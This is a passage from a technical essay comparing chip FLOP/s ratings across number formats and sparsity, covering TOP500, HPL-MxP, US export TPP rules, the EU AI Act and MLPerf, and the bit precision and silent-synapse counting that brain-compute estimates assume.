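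The gap is much wider in complete workloads because a narrower format speeds up only some of the work. The training result comes from PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan*, which used an early version of the software. FP8 would give a speedup of 1.25 if it halved the time for 40% of the work and left the other 60% unchanged. If FP4 then cut the time for that 40% to a quarter of what it was in BF16, the whole job would take 70% as long as in BF16, a speedup of 1.43, while the peak rating would be four times as high. A job that had used 40% of the BF16 peak would use 14% of the FP4 peak.

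A narrower format can even make a program slower. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran traced the 0.86 in the last row of the table to the software, which converted numbers to FP8 in a separate step that took more time than the faster multiplication saved. NVIDIA saw little benefit from narrower formats in one of its own large training runs, on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed FP4, FP8 and BF16, but engineers sometimes switched it to BF16 alone for debugging, and the number of operations per second stayed roughly the same. This shows that a much higher rating may bring no more speed, even for the company that designed the chip. It doesn't show that FP4 is useless for training, because the comparison wasn't controlled and the model was of an unusual type.

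Programs that do little arithmetic per byte have low utilization even in wide formats. At a bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second, the grid calculation in Matsuoka's example could reach only 29% of Rubin's FP64 rating. An FP4 program that did as little arithmetic per byte would reach less than 0.03% of the FP4 rating.

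## Which figure do rankings, regulators and researchers use?

Organisations that compare computers each use a different figure. The TOP500 list of supercomputers uses a sustained FP64 rate. US export officials multiply a chip's dense rating by the number of bits. The EU counts the operations used to train a model, regardless of their precision, while the MLPerf benchmarks time a task. Epoch AI, a research group, records each number format separately. None has adopted the sparse rating, although an Epoch AI comparison seems to include one by mistake.

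### The TOP500 and its low-precision companion

The TOP500 ranks machines by a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL). Each machine solves *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns, and its score is a fixed operation count, (2/3)*n*³ + (3/2)*n*², divided by the running time. All the arithmetic must be in FP64.

LineShine, a CPU-only machine in Shenzhen, held first place in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It would have ranked second by peak. According to TOP500 (2026), El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, has a slightly higher FP64 peak but sustains only 64% of it on HPL, compared with 80% for LineShine.

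A companion test, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision for most of the work. The machine first solves the equations roughly, usually in 16-bit arithmetic, then corrects the answer in FP64. Suppose a machine can divide only to two significant digits and has to solve 3.1*x* = 20. Its first answer is 6.5. Multiplying this by 3.1 at full precision gives 20.15, which is 0.15 too high. Dividing −0.15 by 3.1 gives −0.048, so the corrected answer is 6.452. Repeating the correction gives 6.45161, which is right to six digits.

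Correcting the rough solution takes far less computation than finding it. With a million equations, finding it takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and each round of correction takes about 4 × 10¹².

Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, explain that the final answer must pass the same accuracy check as in HPL and that the score uses the same operation count. They warn that the results are "not the traditional flop/s" because the precision of the operations varies between stages. The scores below are in exaflops. The HPL-MxP scores come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and, for the Japanese machine Fugaku, from Fujitsu (2024).

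| Machine | FP64 peak | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.74 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 2.82 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Fugaku | 0.54 | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine on HPL-MxP. A machine that gained only from using 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones would speed up about fourfold from HPL to HPL-MxP, and the two machines without GPUs, LineShine and Fugaku, come close to that. El Capitan gains more because its AMD accelerators have fast 16-bit matrix units. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from NVIDIA B200s, had the largest gain on the June 2026 list, 24.4-fold. The B200's dense 16-bit rating is about 60 times its FP64 rating.

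The date when supercomputers reached an exaflop depends on the test. Fugaku passed an exaflop on the low-precision test in 2020, two years before Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to do so on HPL.

Lockwood argues in *HPL-MxP* that the newer test measures little more than matrix-unit speed. Computing the rough solution takes nearly all the time on a large machine, so going from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the score, although the problem and the final accuracy stay the same. The test also uses equations that are unusually easy to solve at low precision. When FP8 entries began to appear around November 2025, the organisers required at least 16 bits. That seems sensible, but it restricts the choice of precision that the test was designed to allow.

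A third benchmark, HPCG, measures performance on work limited by memory, which the other two tests do not, and its scores are far lower. LineShine has the highest HPCG score, 22 petaflops (22 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), which is 1% of its HPL score. Fugaku was ninth on HPL in June 2026 but third on HPCG, with 16 petaflops.

### Operations times bits in US export rules

US officials need a single number that says whether a chip is too powerful to export without a licence. They can't use an FP64 rate, because a chip with almost no FP64 circuits may be excellent for AI. They can't simply take the highest rating either, because a chipmaker could then lower it by leaving out the narrowest format. Their solution is "total processing performance", or TPP:

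TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

As on datasheets, each multiply-add counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, so the format of the running sum doesn't matter. The current export-control definition dates from October 2023, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry for AI chips in a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

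For the H100, the calculation looks like this:

| H100 format | Dense rating (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, matrix | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP32, vector | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| BF16, matrix | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| FP8, matrix | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The highest result counts, so the H100's TPP is 15,832. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to restricted destinations, and the A100 is just above that threshold at 4,992. Under a technical note to the rule, exporters use the dense figure for chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices.

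The rule can also cover a chip with a lower TPP if its performance density, or performance per square millimetre of silicon, is high. This criterion makes it harder to get around the limit by using several small chips. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the other criteria as performance density and whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. CSET says a CPU would also need a licence if it passed the thresholds.

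From the A100 to the B200, the TPP formula gave almost the same result in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, but Rubin's TPP is 64,000 in BF16 and 140,000 in FP8 or FP4.

The formula also gives FP64 little weight. It counts one FP64 operation as eight FP8 operations, but emulating one on Rubin takes as long as 88 FP8 operations. That is probably acceptable for officials worried about AI, but the formula would be a poor way to compare machines for weather forecasting.

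The thresholds changed twice in 2026, but the formula stayed the same. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on exports to China and Macau for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Their TPPs are about 15,800 and 20,800 when calculated from dense 8-bit ratings. Sparse ratings would raise these to about 31,700 and 41,600, and neither chip would qualify, so the new threshold only makes sense if TPP is calculated from dense ratings. The bandwidth limit is needed to cover memory speed because TPP doesn't measure it. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory faster and can therefore generate text faster.

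The second change took effect on 19 November. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s or 86 Rubins. One rack of 72 Rubins has about 10 million TPP, so a second rack would exceed the limit. If TPP counted sparse ratings, the limit would be 379 H100s.

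### Training operations in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. It doesn't distinguish between formats, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP64 one. Read literally, the definition leaves out integer arithmetic. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts both, with a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

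The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total number of training operations, and neither adjusts for precision. The first counts about six operations per model weight for each token of training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in either BF16 or FP8, although training in FP8 would take less time. This is reasonable for a rule about models, since the count should be the same if both formats produce an equally capable model.

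The second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the peak rating and the share of that peak the chips reached. Using the wrong rating can badly distort the result. If a developer trains on 10,000 H100s at 25% of their dense BF16 rating, the average for the NVIDIA training jobs described earlier, the run passes 10²⁵ operations after about 47 days. Someone who used the sparse rating from NVIDIA's product page and kept the 25% would calculate 23 days.

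### Timing a task with MLPerf

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how systems perform on given models instead of counting operations. For training, companies report how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. For inference, they report how fast a system runs a trained model, which usually has to keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the accuracy of a reference version.

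A company can therefore benefit from FP4's speed only if the model still works in FP4. Sparsity is more restricted. In the "closed" division, where everyone has to run an equivalent model, the inference rules forbid pruning nonzero weights, which is the usual way of getting a network into 2:4 form.

However, each MLPerf result is tied to one task. It covers the chips, the links between them and the software, which makes it useful to a buyer with similar work. But it is hard to convert into FLOP/s for a different job, and the tasks change as models do, so old and new results are hard to compare.

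### Epoch AI and the 59-fold H100

Epoch AI takes its performance figures for more than 180 accelerators mainly from datasheets. It separates FP32, TF32, 16-bit matrix arithmetic and INT8 in its trend data, which prevents the most common mistake, plotting an old chip's FP32 rating and a new chip's 8-bit rating on the same trend line.

However, Epoch AI also writes in its text that the H100 is "59x faster in INT8 than in FP32". The table beside that sentence lists 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in INT8 and 6.7 × 10¹³ in FP32, a factor of 30. NVIDIA's unrounded dense ratings give the same result (1,979 ÷ 67). The table is right, but the sentence overstates the speedup by a factor of two, almost certainly because it compares the sparse INT8 rating with the dense FP32 rating (3,958 ÷ 67 ≈ 59).

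A second inconsistency is in Epoch AI's data, which has one series for "FP16" and another for 16-bit matrix units. The FP16 series lists the H100 at its vector rating, 130 trillion operations per second, but the B200 at its matrix rating, 2,200 trillion. This makes the B200 look 17 times as fast as the H100, while the matrix series puts it at 2.2 times as fast.

Even a consistent series can mislead if chipmakers stop prioritizing the format, as NVIDIA did with INT8 on Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI lists that chip at 160 trillion INT8 operations per second (NVIDIA's totals imply about 190 trillion), so Epoch's INT8 series makes AI chips look much worse in 2025 than in 2024. The two sets of trend data have no series for FP8 or FP4, where most of the recent growth has been.

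### Common ground and conflicts

The TOP500, the export rules, MLPerf's closed division and Epoch AI's tables all keep 2:4 sparsity from inflating their results. This is a strong precedent for leaving sparsity out of other comparisons, especially since export officials chose dense ratings even though they had good reason to choose a strict measure.

There is no such agreement on what a low-precision operation is worth. HPL doesn't allow FP8 at all. HPL-MxP gives an FP16 operation the same credit as an FP64 one but now excludes FP8. Under the export formula, an FP8 operation is worth an eighth of an FP64 operation, and under the AI Act the two are equal. These choices are enough to reverse the order of three NVIDIA chips:

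| Measure | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP64, trillion operations per second | 67 | 37 | 1.3 |
| Dense BF16, trillion operations per second | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Dense INT8, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 190 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | 54,000 |

Of the three chips, the H100 has the highest native FP64 rating, the B200 the highest INT8 rating and the B300 the highest TPP. The B300's native FP64 rating is about one-fiftieth of the H100's, but its TPP is 3.4 times as high.

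## How many bits does the computation credited to the brain need?

An 8-bit rating is comparable to a brain estimate only if 8 bits are enough for the computation the estimate describes. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has no stated number format, so we have to infer one from other evidence. Measurements of synapses suggest that about 5 bits are enough to store the strength of a connection. Simulations of neurons usually need far more, often 32 bits, for quantities that change slowly. Engineers have trained large language models with most of the multiplications in 4 bits while keeping the main copy of the weights in 32.

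### Synapse sizes in 26 steps

The strength of many synapses is hard to measure directly, but their size is visible under an electron microscope. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulges on the receiving neuron's branches (dendrites), and stronger synapses tend to have spines with larger heads.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to find out how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. Sometimes one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, so they should be the same size if experience determines their strength. Any difference shows how imprecise the process is. In tissue from three rats, taken from a brain region important for memory, the team found 17 usable pairs. The two spine heads in a typical pair were very similar, with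 a standard deviation of 8.3% of their mean volume. When one fibre's synapses were on different dendrites, their sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs.

Spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60. To count the distinguishable sizes, the team asked how far apart two sizes must be for an ideal observer to tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With 8.3% variation, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

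number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

Storing one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

These steps are equal in ratio, much like those between floating-point numbers. A factor of 60 is almost six doublings, so the range has four to five steps per doubling. Of the two FP8 formats, E5M2 has four steps per doubling and E4M3 has eight, while FP4 has only two. By this measure, FP8 is about right for a synapse's strength and FP4 is too coarse.

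### Doubts about the 26 sizes

The 8.3% figure comes from a small sample of 17 pairs. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed part of the same tissue, with only 10 pairs, and got a typical variation of 12%. They sorted all 288 spines into bins of that width and found 24 sizes, give or take 5.4. That allows up to 4.6 bits, or 4.1 after correcting for some sizes being more common.

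They also criticise the earlier method for being too sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from another dataset would raise the earlier method's count of sizes from 26 to 39, but theirs only from 24 to 25. The criticism is fair, but it hardly affects the choice of number format, because each extra bit doubles the number of sizes a format can represent. Even 39 sizes need only 5.3 bits.

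A more serious doubt is whether such fine size differences reflect anything the brain has learned. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner et al., 2022) examined 160 cases in mouse visual cortex where one neuron made two synapses on another. The sizes fitted a model with two states, small and large, plus continuous variation within each state. The two synapses were usually in the same state, but one synapse's variation within that state was unrelated to the other's. On this evidence, activity might set only one bit, and the remaining variation might be random drift. However, the two synapses were often on different branches, typically 46 micrometres apart, while the rat pairs were within a few micrometres of each other. The two-state pattern also disappeared when the team included a broader range of cortical synapses.

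Synapses drift in size. In *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) followed synapses between rat neurons grown in a dish. They attributed about 40% of the size changes to the particular spikes a synapse had received and about half to spontaneous processes within the synapse. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size, or roughly two of the 17% steps. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* describes similar fluctuations even after a drug has silenced the network.

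If brains work despite such drift, they can probably tolerate rounding errors of similar size. A range of 37% is about 18% either side of the middle. Rounding to E4M3 changes a number by at most about 6%, and rounding to FP4 changes it by up to 20%, or more for FP4's smallest values. The comparison is rough because Dvorkin and Ziv measured the brightness of a fluorescent protein, not the strength of synapses in a living brain.

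A synapse's size is also only a proxy for its strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, a study of cat visual cortex, notes that researchers commonly assume the two are linked but are still some way from understanding the link there. It cites recordings from rat cortex in which the response to a spike varied 20-fold between pairs of neurons. Simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in how likely synapses were to release transmitter.

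Even if all 26 sizes correspond to different strengths, a network may not be able to use them all. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting states gives an upper limit, which only an observer with direct access to the synapse could be sure of reaching. However, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that synapses with a limited number of strengths can store about as much as continuous ones when each neuron has about as many synapses as real neurons have.

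Most of these doubts suggest that the true figure is below 4.7 bits. The main reason it could be higher is that errors in measuring the spines would make paired synapses look less alike than they are. Eight bits therefore leaves a comfortable margin for the strength of a synapse, which supports Carlsmith's guess that 8 bits would be adequate for a synaptic event.

### Unreliable release and spike timing

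A single spike reveals very little about a synapse's strength, because many spikes release no transmitter at all. Suppose each spike has a probability *p* of causing a release. To estimate the average response to within 8.3%, one would need this many spikes:

*n* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × 0.083²)

Bartol and colleagues calculate that this is about 1,300 spikes if *p* is 10% and 145 if it is 50%. At one spike per second, 1,300 spikes take 22 minutes. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 0.1 spikes per second, they take more than three and a half hours.

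A computer can leave out this noise by using the average response every time. Bartol and colleagues suggest, however, that the noise could save energy or stop the brain from learning accidental patterns. A program that needed the noise would have to generate random numbers, which takes extra operations but not more bits per number.

The timing of a spike can also carry information. Placing a spike within a second to the nearest millisecond takes about 10 bits, twice as many as the synapse's strength. A simulation advances in small time steps, and the step in which a neuron fires gives the time of the spike, so the weights don't need 10 bits for this. More precise timing takes more steps. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) says that 0.1 milliseconds is becoming the informal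 standard for accurate simulations. Steps of that length require ten times as many updates as steps of 1 millisecond. Each update is also smaller, and smaller updates need more bits.

### Rounding errors in simulated neurons

Hopkins and colleagues ran their tests on SpiNNaker, a computer for simulating large networks of spiking neurons. Its processors can only do integer arithmetic directly, so its programs mostly use fixed-point numbers, which keep the binary point in the same place. The usual format has 32 bits, 15 of them after the point, so neighbouring numbers are always 1/32,768 apart.

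The team compared three ways of rounding. Rounding down drops the surplus digits, and rounding to nearest picks the closest available number. Stochastic rounding picks the number above or below at random, with the nearer one more likely. If only whole numbers are available, 13.4 becomes 13 with 60% probability and 14 with 40%, so the average is still 13.4.

They fed a constant current to a simulated Izhikevich neuron, a fairly simple model that reproduces several kinds of real firing, and compared its 650th spike with the same spike in FP64. These are the results for a regularly firing neuron with one of the four solution methods they tried:

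| Arithmetic | Timing of the 650th spike |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 7 milliseconds late |
| 32-bit fixed point, rounding down | 173 milliseconds early |
| 32-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | 2 milliseconds early |
| 32-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | 1 millisecond early on average |
| 16-bit fixed point, rounding down | 22.8 seconds early |
| 16-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | the neuron never fires |
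| 16-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | 0.36 seconds late on average |

The simulated neuron's 650th spike should come after about 69 seconds. With 32 bits, the worst error is only 0.25% of that time, and it seems unlikely that a real neuron with unreliable inputs would be that precise. With 16 bits and rounding down, the spike comes after about 46 seconds. With 16 bits and rounding to nearest, an intermediate result is too small for the format and becomes zero, so the neuron's main variable stops changing and the neuron never fires. With stochastic rounding it does fire, because small results sometimes round up.

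Accuracy depends on the number format, rounding and scaling as well as the number of bits. In all eight combinations of neuron type and solution method, 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic with stochastic rounding came closer to the FP64 results than FP32 did. Some of the error in the team's earlier work came from a compiler that rounded constants such as 0.04 down. The team also suggests that rescaling the variables to make better use of the 16-bit format might improve its results.

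### Why slow quantities need more bits

A quantity that changes slowly needs more bits than the signals that drive it, because each update is tiny compared with the quantity. Suppose a quantity in a simulated neuron fades over about a second, and the program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds. Each update reduces it by one ten-thousandth, for example from 1.5 to 1.49985. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so the result rounds back to 1.5 every time and the quantity never fades.

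FP16, with steps of 1/1,024, fails in the same way. A format needs about 14 significant binary digits for the quantity to change at all, and several more for it to fade at the right speed. FP32 has 24, which is enough here, but a quantity that fades over an hour would need 26 at the same time step. The spike that drives either quantity can be stored in one bit.

Programmers can get around this by updating slow quantities less often or by rounding stochastically. Hopkins and colleagues describe how Intel's Loihi, a chip for spiking networks, keeps a 7-bit record of recent spikes at each synapse and rounds it stochastically. They also cite an early study of artificial networks in which training began to fail below 12 bits because most changes to the weights rounded to zero. With stochastic rounding, the networks performed well at as few as 4 bits.

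### Training networks in FP8 and FP4

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls FP8 training "now widely adopted" and tests 4-bit training against an FP8 baseline. The company later used NVFP4, its 4-bit format with shared scale factors, to train the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on two smaller models, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested several methods on another smaller model.

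The table shows how much NVFP4 raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Two of the models use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 12B test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | BF16, short runs | under 0.4% on average |
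| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% |

A gap of this size has little effect on most tests. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did slightly better than the FP8 version in maths but about three points worse in programming, though NVIDIA suspects the programming gap could be noise.

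To test the effect of 4-bit training on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took the model at three points in its training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses with those of the 4-bit run. The result is less certain than a comparison with a model trained in BF16 from the start. If 4-bit training had done lasting damage before those points, both branches would share it, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it. NVIDIA considers the method a reasonable proxy because switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost accuracy. The run also became unstable at one stage, and switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic probably wasn't the main cause.

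All of these models used more than 4 bits for some parts. In its 12-billion-weight model, NVIDIA kept about 16% of the main layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Attention, the conversion of tokens into numbers and the final output stayed in BF16 or FP32. The matrix units summed the products of 4-bit numbers in FP32. The main copy of the weights and the running averages that guide their updates were also in FP32. Training changes each weight in tiny steps, so the weights change slowly, like the slow quantities in the simulated neuron. NVIDIA used stochastic rounding for the numbers that determine these changes, the same remedy as on SpiNNaker.

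Keeping some layers at higher precision seems to be necessary. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They warn that short tests can mislead, because the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The Llama-8B result therefore calls for caution, since it comes from a run of 160 billion tokens. In that test, a 4-bit model had 0.87% extra loss with its last four blocks kept in BF16 and 1.34% without this exception. With a different 4-bit format, the extra loss ranged from 2.11% to 6.53%, depending on how the software prepared the numbers. We can therefore predict little about a model's accuracy from knowing only that its training was "4-bit".

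Even a small share of wider arithmetic keeps a chip well below its FP4 rating. If Rubin does 85% of a model's multiplications in FP4 and 15% in BF16, its highest possible rate is 1 ÷ (0.85/35,000 + 0.15/4,000), or about 16,200 trillion operations per second. That is less than half its FP4 rating and slightly below its FP8 rating. If the wider layers used FP8 instead, which NVIDIA also suggests, the highest possible rate would be about 30,400 trillion.

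Running a trained model in 4 bits is easier than training one in 4 bits. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that a model with 120 billion weights kept a median of 99.62% of its BF16 accuracy across 36 tests after conversion to NVFP4. Here too, some parts of the model used wider formats.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training later. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's "widely adopted", but Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 of its 837 models. Many leading developers publish few details, and Epoch AI found that new formats tend to appear early in larger models, so actual adoption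 may be further ahead. Still, a chip can have an FP8 or FP4 rating for years before most developers train in that format.

### Matching performance or simulating neurons

The right number format depends on whether a brain estimate is for the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks or to simulate its neurons faithfully. Carlsmith's estimate has elements of both, because he counts the operations of a model of neurons but requires only that the model perform the brain's tasks.

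If the aim is to match performance, the relevant formats are those that can train capable networks. FP8 is a safe choice for most of the matrix multiplication, and FP4 is plausible if some layers use more bits. Evidence from training matters more than evidence from running a finished model, because a brain learns as it works and Carlsmith tries to include learning in his estimate.

Language models are the best evidence available of what low-precision arithmetic can achieve, but they aren't brains, and another kind of network might need more precision. A stronger objection is that the number of operations may depend on the format. Agrusa and colleagues describe earlier work linking 4-bit rounding errors to less efficient use of a model's weights and training data, so a 4-bit network might need to be somewhat larger, or train for longer, to perform as well. With loss gaps of around 1%, the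 extra work is probably modest, but a brain estimate calculated without a format in mind doesn't allow for it.

In a simulation of neurons, synapse strengths fit comfortably in 8 bits, but the neurons' changing voltages and other slow quantities need about 32, or 16 with careful scaling and rounding. The higher-precision work could be a large part of the total, since Carlsmith estimates the same range of compute for deciding when neurons fire as for synapses.

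Suppose a simulation has a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half for FP8 matrix multiplication and half for FP32 vector work. To do one second's worth of this work at its peak ratings, Rubin would need about 0.03 seconds for the matrix multiplication and 3.8 seconds for the vector work, so the FP8 rating would hardly affect the total time.

### Do analog signals have a bit width?

Some people would reject the question, arguing that voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, so no number of bits can describe them exactly. Even spikes aren't purely on or off, because their height and width depend on the neuron's voltage beforehand and affect how strongly the synapse responds (Zbili and Debanne, 2019, *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*).

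Noise limits how many levels of a continuous signal can be told apart, so a signal in the brain can be assigned a number of bits even though the brain has no number format. If a voltage varies over 60 millivolts with noise of about half a millivolt, it has roughly 120 distinguishable levels, which take about 7 bits. Further bits would mostly record the noise. The 26 synapse sizes come from the same kind of reasoning. The variation in spikes could likewise be represented by a number of a few bits attached to each spike. Using that number would require a multiplication at each synapse, where Carlsmith's low estimate has only an addition, so it would affect the number of operations as well as their format.

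The noise level is only a rough guide to the bits a simulation needs. Averaging can recover detail finer than the noise, and a little noise can make a calculation more accurate. When Hopkins and colleagues added a small random signal to the neuron's input, the FP32 results moved closer to FP64 in every case, probably because the rounding errors became more random and tended to cancel. Where errors build up in one direction, as in the neuron that never fired, a simulation needs more bits than the signal's noise suggests.

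## Do brain estimates count the synapses that stay silent?

Some estimates count silent synapses and others don't, and the choice can change the result by a factor of 100 or more. Estimates based on synaptic events leave them out, since a synapse with no incoming spike requires no computation. Other estimates assume that the computer updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. A chip's sparse rating counts the multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so a comparison with the brain depends on whether the brain estimate also counts silent synapses.

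### Events and time steps

Take 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second, and allow one operation per update:

| What the computer updates | Updates per second | Share with a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Only synapses that receive a spike | 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| Every synapse, 100 steps per second | 10¹⁶ | 1% |
| Every synapse, 10,000 steps per second | 10¹⁸ | 0.01% |

The last row uses the 0.1-millisecond step that is common in accurate simulations. Shorter steps raise the time-step count but don't change the event count, because the number of spikes the brain produces doesn't depend on the step length.

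Carlsmith's figure for synapses is an event count, because he multiplies the number of synapses by their average firing rate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does the same with 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ events per second. It compares this range with computers' scores in TEPS, or "traversed edges per second", the rate at which a computer follows links through a large random network. Both measures exclude links that carry no signal. The best machine of 2014, the US supercomputer Sequoia, followed almost 24 trillion links per second, near the bottom of the brain's range. The comparison is rough, since nodes in the benchmark have about 32 links each and neurons have thousands.

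A comparison with a sparse rating lacks that balance. Rubin's FP4 rating of 50,000 trillion operations per second "with sparsity" is 500 times an event count of 10¹⁴ per second, which would make one GPU equal to 500 brains. The dense rating of 35,000 trillion would make it equal to 350. The gap arises because the sparse rating includes operations on zeros that Rubin skips, while the event count already leaves out silent synapses.

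A sparse rating would be easier to defend for a time-step count if the chip could skip the zeros from silent inputs. A commenter on a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 steps per second, got 6.8 × 10¹⁶, and concluded that 17 H100s would match a brain. That implies 4,000 trillion operations per second per H100, which is the chip's sparse 8-bit rating. But the H100 can skip only zeros among the weights, and the zeros here are all silent inputs, because the count includes only connections that exist. The dense rating gives 34 H100s, or 69 if each multiply-add counts as two operations, as it does in the rating.

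It isn't always clear whether an author is counting silent synapses. Some earlier authors put the firing rate as high as 100 spikes per second, which with 10¹⁴ synapses gives 10¹⁶ operations per second whether or not silent synapses are counted.

### Scattered zeros and the 2:4 pattern

Most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them, which corresponds to a zero in a weight matrix. Most synapses that do exist are silent at any given moment, which corresponds to a zero input.

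*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of a standard model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, which contains about 100,000 neurons. Ten simulated seconds produce about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. Each spike therefore reaches about 3,900 synapses on average, and so at most about 4% of the neurons in the patch. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron fires on average about once every 4,000 steps.

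Connections are even rarer over longer distances. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) simulates 32 areas of macaque cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Those synapses could link at most 0.14% of the possible pairs of neurons.

The 2:4 pattern, with at least two zeros in every four weights, can exploit very little of this. Suppose a tenth of the possible connections in a patch exist, scattered at random. A thousand groups of four then have 4,000 positions and 400 synapses. At one spike per second and 100 steps per second, about four of those synapses receive a spike in any one step:

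| Method | Operations per step |
|---|---|
| Dense matrix unit | 4,000 multiply-adds |
| Matrix unit with 2:4 sparsity | 2,000 multiply-adds |
| Software that follows spikes | 4 additions |

About two thirds of the groups would contain no synapses, but the 2:4 hardware would still perform two multiply-adds for each. A few groups would have three or four synapses, and fitting them into the pattern would mean deleting about 1% of all synapses. The chip would do half the work of a dense unit, although skipping all the brain's zeros would reduce that work to a thousandth of the dense amount.

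Rubin's activation sparsity is closer to the brain's, because the brain's silent synapses also change from moment to moment. But the chip still keeps two of every four inputs, while in this example only one synapse in 100 is active.

### Byrnes and Cannell on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

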